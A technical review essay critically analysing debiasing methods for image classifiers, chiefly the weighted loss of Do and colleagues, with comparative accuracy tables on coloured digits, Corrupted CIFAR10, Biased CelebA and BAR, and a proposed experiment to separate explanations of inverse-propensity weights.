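The networks in the last two columns saw 16 versions of each CIFAR-100 image and 8 of each ImageNet image. Averaging the losses gave higher accuracy, even when Botev and colleagues also averaged predictions at test time. It also made the network's predictions more alike across versions of the same image. Botev and colleagues suggest that when the loss depends only on the average prediction, a few confident predictions can dominate the average, so that training does little to correct the others, and Classifier A has exactly this pattern.

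When Botev and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between the predictions, the two training methods performed almost equally, at 75.9% and 75.8% on CIFAR-100 and 80.1% and 80.4% on ImageNet. The advantage of averaging losses therefore seems to come from making individual predictions agree. Crops and flips are not spurious attributes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coloured digits or birds.

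*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) argues that training on an average is not inherently flawed. The paper averages a network's scores while training it to decode speech from brain recordings, and reports the best results so far on that task. It notes that any spread in the predictions that leaves the joint loss unchanged must raise the average individual loss by the same amount, so a jointly trained model gains nothing on the training set by inflating diversity. On this view, separate losses add a constraint that can rule out extreme predictions even when their average would be more accurate. The poor results with ensembles would then come from the particular networks or problems. The argument does not apply to a classifier that makes only one prediction per image, since it cannot benefit from a good average.

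### The weighted loss without the bound

On correctly labelled coloured digits, the inequality that Do and colleagues state is true. The same holds for other benchmarks to the extent that the class attribute settles the label, as the object does in Corrupted CIFAR10. The corrected derivation for these cases is

E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | do(u_n)) ] ≤ E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | x_n) · p(u_n) / p(u_n | b_n) ] ≤ E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | x_n) / p(u_n | b_n) ].

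The middle term is the balanced loss, and the last is the weighted loss of Do and colleagues. The link between the weights and a balanced population is a stronger reason to use them than the inequality on the left, because researchers test debiased classifiers on such a population. This link also explains why B should outperform A, which the interventional loss does not.

Do and colleagues come close to this account in their conclusion, where they write that their method works by "balancing the sampling distribution during learning". They list this as a limitation because bias balancing corrects the classifier's output directly.

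## What the experiments show about the weights

Do and colleagues tested their method on four image datasets: the coloured digits, Corrupted CIFAR10, Biased CelebA and BAR. Biased CelebA is the hair-colour task on photographs chosen so that hair colour is closely tied to gender. In these first three datasets, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the images were conflicting. BAR has photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving, that people usually do in particular places. It has no labels for places, and its test images show the actions in unusual ones.

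Do and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the digits and versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the other datasets. They used the same networks, optimizers and data augmentation for all methods. Unlike some studies, they did not change the colours of training images at random, because this can remove a colour bias without any debiasing method.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. Weighted sampling, the weighted loss and bias balancing all use recorded bias labels. The last column gives accuracy for the weighted loss when its weights come from a biased classifier, a method that needs no bias labels.

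| Dataset | Conflicting | Ordinary | Weighted sampling | Weighted loss | Bias balancing | Weighted loss, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 80.18 | 96.15 | 96.16 | 97.44 | 95.57 |
| Coloured digits | 1% | 87.48 | 97.58 | 97.11 | 97.89 | 97.18 |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 97.04 | 98.92 | 98.55 | 98.92 | 98.61 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 0.5% | 28.00 | 31.02 | 36.50 | 45.52 | 45.76 |
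| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 1% | 34.56 | 40.06 | 46.41 | 53.18 | 51.64 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 5% | 59.33 | 69.91 | 70.29 | 72.60 | 70.45 |
| Biased CelebA | 0.5% | 77.43 | 78.48 | 86.49 | 87.74 | 87.54 |
| Biased CelebA | 1% | 80.58 | 82.41 | 85.32 | 87.82 | 86.38 |
| Biased CelebA | 5% | 86.35 | 86.90 | 87.83 | 88.78 | 87.43 |

Weights helped in every setting. All three explanations of the weights predict this, though Do and colleagues take it as support for their analysis. Weighted sampling did better than the weighted loss on the digits with 1% and 5% conflicting images, although Do and colleagues write that the weighted loss consistently beats it.

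### Why bias balancing does better

With recorded labels, bias balancing beat the weighted loss in all nine settings. Both methods get p(y | b) by counting and have the same ideal classifier, so the gap must come from how the networks train on limited data. On Corrupted CIFAR10, the gap shrinks from 9.0 points to 2.3 as conflicting images become more common.

Do and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. Bias balancing corrects the classifier's output instead of the training data, so it neither repeats a few images nor multiplies their losses by large factors. It also corrects the probability of every class for each image, while a weight depends only on the recorded label. The training curves fit the first explanation. On Corrupted CIFAR10, weighted sampling improved quickly and then got worse, while the weighted loss improved slowly but steadily. No experiment isolates either explanation.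 The upper bound doesn't help explain the gap, because bias balancing does not minimise the weighted loss.

### Estimated weights that beat the true ones

On Corrupted CIFAR10 with 0.5% conflicting images, estimated weights reached 45.76% and weights from true labels only 36.50%. This is odd if the estimates are valuable because they approximate the true propensities. With 1% conflicting images the estimated weights were still 5.2 points ahead. The other differences are about one point or less, and two of them favour the true weights. (For Biased CelebA at 0.5%, Do and colleagues give 87.54% in one table and 87.18% in another.)

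Tuning may account for some of this. The estimated weights depend on the cap γ and on how long the biased classifier trains, while counting recorded labels leaves much less to tune. Do and colleagues report the best cap and training length for each dataset, but they describe no validation criterion, and their plots compare settings by test accuracy.

Annealing may also explain some of the gap, since Do and colleagues used it with the estimated weights on this dataset. They do not mention it when describing the experiment with true labels, where they report the slow learning that annealing is meant to prevent. Running the true weights with the same annealing schedule would show how much of the gap it explains.

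Another result suggests that the biased classifier's probability estimates were not especially accurate. Do and colleagues also ran bias balancing with these estimates in place of the counted probabilities, again with 0.5% conflicting images. Accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR10 fell by about 7 points, from 45.52% to 38.35%, whereas the same substitution had raised accuracy with the weighted loss by 9 points. Bias balancing needs a probability for every class, so errors may hurt it more. Still, the weighted loss is unlikely to have gained because the classifier estimated p(y | b) better. On the digits and Biased CelebA, bias balancing with estimated probabilities stayed slightly ahead of the weighted loss, at 96.91% and 87.69%.

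Nam and colleagues found a similarly surprising result in 2020. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, Learning from Failure reached 63.39% accuracy without bias labels, while Group DRO, which uses them, reached 59.67%. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so it is not designed to maximise average accuracy.

### The cap of 200

For the coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, Do and colleagues tried weight caps from 50 to a million, and a cap of 200 gave the highest accuracy on conflicting images. They say theory predicts this value, because 0.995/0.005 is about 200. Conflicting images whose weights reach this cap count about 200 times as much as aligned ones.

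The inverse propensity is much larger. Do and colleagues built the dataset with Nam and colleagues' code, which spreads the conflicting images evenly over the nine other colours. The changes that Do and colleagues list affect which colours are used, not how they are assigned to digits. A zero therefore has any particular wrong colour with probability 0.005/9. Since the ten digits are about equally common, this is also the propensity p(u | b), and its inverse is 1,800.

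A weight of 200 instead makes the total weight of the conflicting images equal to that of the aligned ones. Each colour's usual digit then has half the weight on that colour, and each of the other nine digits has about 5.6%, so colour remains a strong clue to the digit. With a weight of 1,800, every digit would have 10% of the weight on every colour, and conflicting images would make up 90% of the total, as they do in the test set.

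Do and colleagues offer a second check. They divide the average weight of conflicting images by the sum of the two groups' average weights, and find that the best cap makes this ratio equal to the share of aligned images, 0.995. But the ratio equals that share exactly when the two groups have the same total weight. Inverse propensities would give a ratio of 0.9994.

With two classes, the bias attribute has only one wrong value, so equal totals and inverse propensities give the same weights. The next table compares the inverse propensities of conflicting images with the best caps.

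| Conflicting | Inverse propensity, ten classes | Best cap, digits | Best cap, Corrupted CIFAR10 | Inverse propensity, two classes | Best cap, Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000–5,000 | 200 | 500 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,000–5,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 180 | 20 | 500–5,000 | 20 | 500 |

The best cap is about a ninth of the inverse propensity on the digits and mostly above it on the other datasets. On Biased CelebA, the best cap stays at 500 while the inverse propensity falls from 200 to 20. Do and colleagues expect an imperfect biased classifier to need a larger cap, since it gives some conflicting images high probabilities. That may explain the last two datasets, but it means the cap has to be tuned rather than set from theory. On the digits, shape determines the label, so the ideal classifier is the same for any positive weights. The advantage of 200 over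 other caps must therefore come from training or from the small number of conflicting images.

### What a biased classifier estimates

The biased classifier works as intended only if the bias attribute is easier to learn than the class attribute. Nam and colleagues showed the effect of this difference by swapping the tasks. With 99% of the images aligned, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on balanced data, compared with 96.41% when it was also trained on balanced data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same asymmetry in medicine. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, whereas one trained to recognise the source hardly used the patient's condition.

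The length of the biased classifier's training also matters. On digits with 1% conflicting images, Do and colleagues tried 2 to 80 epochs. Shorter training gave better final classifiers down to about 10 epochs. Below that, the biased classifier could be too inaccurate even on colour. With 5% conflicting images, ten epochs were too many because the biased classifier reached about 90% accuracy on the test set, which meant it had learned shape. The best length there was one or two epochs, but on Biased CelebA it was 160. Do and colleagues acknowledge that training length is hard to control when the amount of bias is unknown.

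The probabilities also don't behave like estimates of p(y | b). Accurate estimates would settle at the true frequency of the conflicting labels. But as the biased classifier trained, its average cross-entropy on the conflicting training images rose even as it classified more of them correctly. On the digits, this happened only early in training. Do and colleagues suspect that generalized cross-entropy ignores images whose labels have low probabilities, so the probabilities for those still misclassified keep falling.

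Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that the usual biased classifier is not biased enough. It relied on the bias attribute less than a network trained on recorded bias labels did, and it picked up only parts of the attribute. When the bias was gender, some networks used the lips and others the hairstyle, depending on their random starting values. To fix this, they briefly trained several biased classifiers, combined their predictions by voting to identify images that conflict with the bias, and trained a new biased classifier without those images. This improved Learning from Failure and a related method.

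The remedy is hard to reconcile with interpreting the biased classifier's probabilities as propensities. A classifier that has seen no green zeros cannot learn how rare they are, and will tend to give them a probability near zero. If this makes debiasing work better, the biased classifier is useful because it separates two groups of images, whether or not its probabilities are correct.

The probabilities matter more when labels are uncertain. Xiong, Chen and colleagues studied biased text classifiers in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021). On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the biased classifier saw only features such as how many words the sentences shared. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, it saw only the claim. A classifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the predictions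 to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. The calibration errors were 9.83 on MNLI and 7.12 on FEVER, where zero is perfect. These classifiers never saw the evidence they would have needed to learn the class attribute, so poor calibration is a separate problem from training too long.

Xiong and colleagues proved that, once the calibration error passes a threshold, a larger error lowers the debiased classifier's accuracy. The threshold is higher when the class attribute nearly determines the label. They then adjusted the biased classifiers' probabilities with a standard calibration method before computing weights of 1/p(y | b). On FEVER, this cut the calibration error from 7.11 to 1.73 and raised accuracy on a test set without the bias from 60.8% to 63.8%. On MNLI, accuracy on a comparable test set rose from 68.4% to 69.4%.

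Calibration helped inconsistently on images. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about what a picture shows than about whether one sentence implies another. This fits the mathematics of the weights, because errors in p(y | b) do not change the ideal classifier if the image determines the label.

### Other rules for the same job

Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, also start from a biased classifier trained with generalized cross-entropy. Their method, PGD, samples each image in proportion to the size of its gradient, the change to the network that the image calls for. They use only the final layer, where the weight is

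w_n = ‖p_n − e_n‖ · ‖h_n‖.

Here p_n is the biased classifier's list of class probabilities, e_n is a list with a one for the recorded label and zeros elsewhere, and h_n is the image's feature vector. The weight is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and about 1.4 times the length of h_n when it is confident and wrong.

Even if the biased classifier output p(y | b) exactly, the rules would give different weights, according to a calculation that is not in these papers. On the digits with 0.5% conflicting images, inverse propensities would give a conflicting image 1,791 times the weight of an aligned one. PGD would give it about 268 times the weight if the feature vectors had equal lengths. Learning from Failure, which compares the losses of its two networks, would give it about 94 times the weight if the debiased network's loss were 0.5 on both images. With two classes, PGD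 and inverse propensities would agree exactly.

Do and colleagues compared all three rules without using bias labels. The weighted loss also beat three other methods, each tested on the digits, Corrupted CIFAR10 or both.

| Dataset | Conflicting | Learning from Failure | PGD | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 93.38 | 96.15 | 95.57 |
| Coloured digits | 1% | 94.09 | 97.93 | 97.18 |
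| Coloured digits | 5% | 97.40 | 98.74 | 98.61 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 0.5% | 41.95 | 44.89 | 45.76 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 1% | 53.36 | 47.38 | 51.64 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 5% | 70.04 | 63.60 | 70.45 |
| Biased CelebA | 0.5% | 77.81 | 78.07 | 87.54 |
| Biased CelebA | 1% | 85.54 | 79.26 | 86.38 |
| Biased CelebA | 5% | 80.22 | 83.47 | 87.43 |
| BAR | Not labelled | 62.09 | 70.49 | 71.24 |

The weighted loss performs best overall, and its clearest lead is on Biased CelebA. On BAR, Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training without debiasing, which reached 68.45%. Do and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the other two methods to their heuristic formulas. However, they tuned only the learning rates of those methods and mostly kept the other settings from the original papers, while they chose the cap and training length of their own method for each dataset.

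PGD's own theory does not involve a confounder. Ahn and colleagues look for the sampling weights that minimise the worst loss over possible changes in how often each kind of image appears. They replace this with a simpler problem about Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters, and solve it for a model with one parameter θ and two groups of examples. The losses are ½(θ + a)² in one group and ½(θ − a)² in the other, and the best weights are proportional to the sizes of the gradients at the unweighted solution. If the groups have M and m members, those sizes are proportional to m and M respectively, so the two groups get equal total weight. A cap of 200 produces the same balance on the digits, where the best cap agrees better with this toy model than with the inverse propensity.

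Scores from different papers are a poor guide to progress. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, ordinary training scored 35.34% in the 2020 paper by Nam and colleagues, 60.94% in experiments by Ahn and colleagues, and 80.18% in experiments by Do and colleagues. The last figure is well above the 63.39% that Learning from Failure first achieved. Much of the rise seems to come from better networks. Do and colleagues note that Learning from Failure scored 52.50% and 63.86% in papers that used simple networks without convolutions, but over 90% with convolutional networks that normalise their internal signals. Without this normalisation, they saw the biased classifier collapse during training.

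### Milder biases

The benchmarks are also far more biased than most real data. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure bias separately for each value of an attribute, by how far the distribution of labels shifts when that value is present. Every example in the usual benchmarks has an attribute value whose shift exceeds their threshold of 0.1, compared with only 8% of examples in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for people convicted of crimes.

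Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on versions of the coloured digits built with these milder patterns. Its accuracy was 63.3% against 89.8% when few colours had a strong link to a digit, and 70.19% against 94.14% on data with no bias. It still helped under the usual severe bias, with 64.6% against 53.4% for ordinary training.

Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to images whose colour is linked to no digit. The biased classifier can learn these images only by their shape, so its loss on them is low and they get small weights. Yet they are the most useful images for learning shape. Scrambling patches of each image while training the biased classifier destroys shape but leaves colour. With this change, accuracy on the unbiased digits rose to 93.18%.

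Exact inverse propensities would not fail this way, because p(y | b) is the same for every colour in unbiased data. If the classes were also equally common, all the weights would be equal. The estimated weights can fail because a biased classifier that finds no shortcut learns the class attribute instead, which makes 1/p_ψ(y | x) largest for difficult images. Do and colleagues did not test their weights with more than 5% conflicting images.

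Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, raised the share to 20% and compared eight debiasing methods with ordinary training. On the digits, ordinary training scored highest, at 92.77%. On a dataset of faces, it reached 95.47%, compared with 83.59% for Learning from Failure. They also found that most earlier studies did not specify how they chose their settings, and proposed choosing them by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting validation images. That requires some bias labels for validation, even when the training method needs none.

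### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In standard benchmarks, the class attribute determines the label, so all three explanations lead to the same choice of classifier. An experiment to tell them apart needs labels that also depend partly on colour. The design and predictions below are not taken from any source.

A program first picks one of ten equally common colours and then a digit, which is the one paired with that colour in 99.5% of images. It labels the image with the digit shown 80% of the time and with the colour's paired digit otherwise. This makes colour a confounder, and every combination of colour and digit occurs with a known propensity. The label matches the digit shown with probability 1.00 on the digit's usual colour and 0.80 on the other nine, so the interventional probability of a matching label is 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.82.

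Every test digit then appears in all ten colours, much like the pairs that Surner and colleagues use in training. The possible outcomes give different probabilities:

| What training achieves | Matching label, usual colour | Matching label, other colours |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier learns the interventional distribution | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Weights 1/p(u given b) balance colour and shape | 1.00 | 0.80 |
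| Weights 1/p(y given b) balance colour and label | 1.00 | Above 0.999 |

The ordinary loss and the loss weighted by 1/p(u | b) have the same ideal classifier. One could test whether the weights do more than change the course of training by running both losses in two settings. In the first, the networks see newly distorted and coloured digits at every step, so they cannot memorise them. If the weights only affect the course of training, both networks should approach the same values, 1.00 and 0.80, perhaps at different speeds. In the second, the networks train on a fixed set of 55,000 images, about 275 of them conflicting, until they fit every label. If the effect of the weights fades, as the theory of separable data suggests, the two networks should become more alike late in training. A gap that persisted with exact weights, no cap and no biased classifier would be evidence that the weights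 have a more lasting effect.
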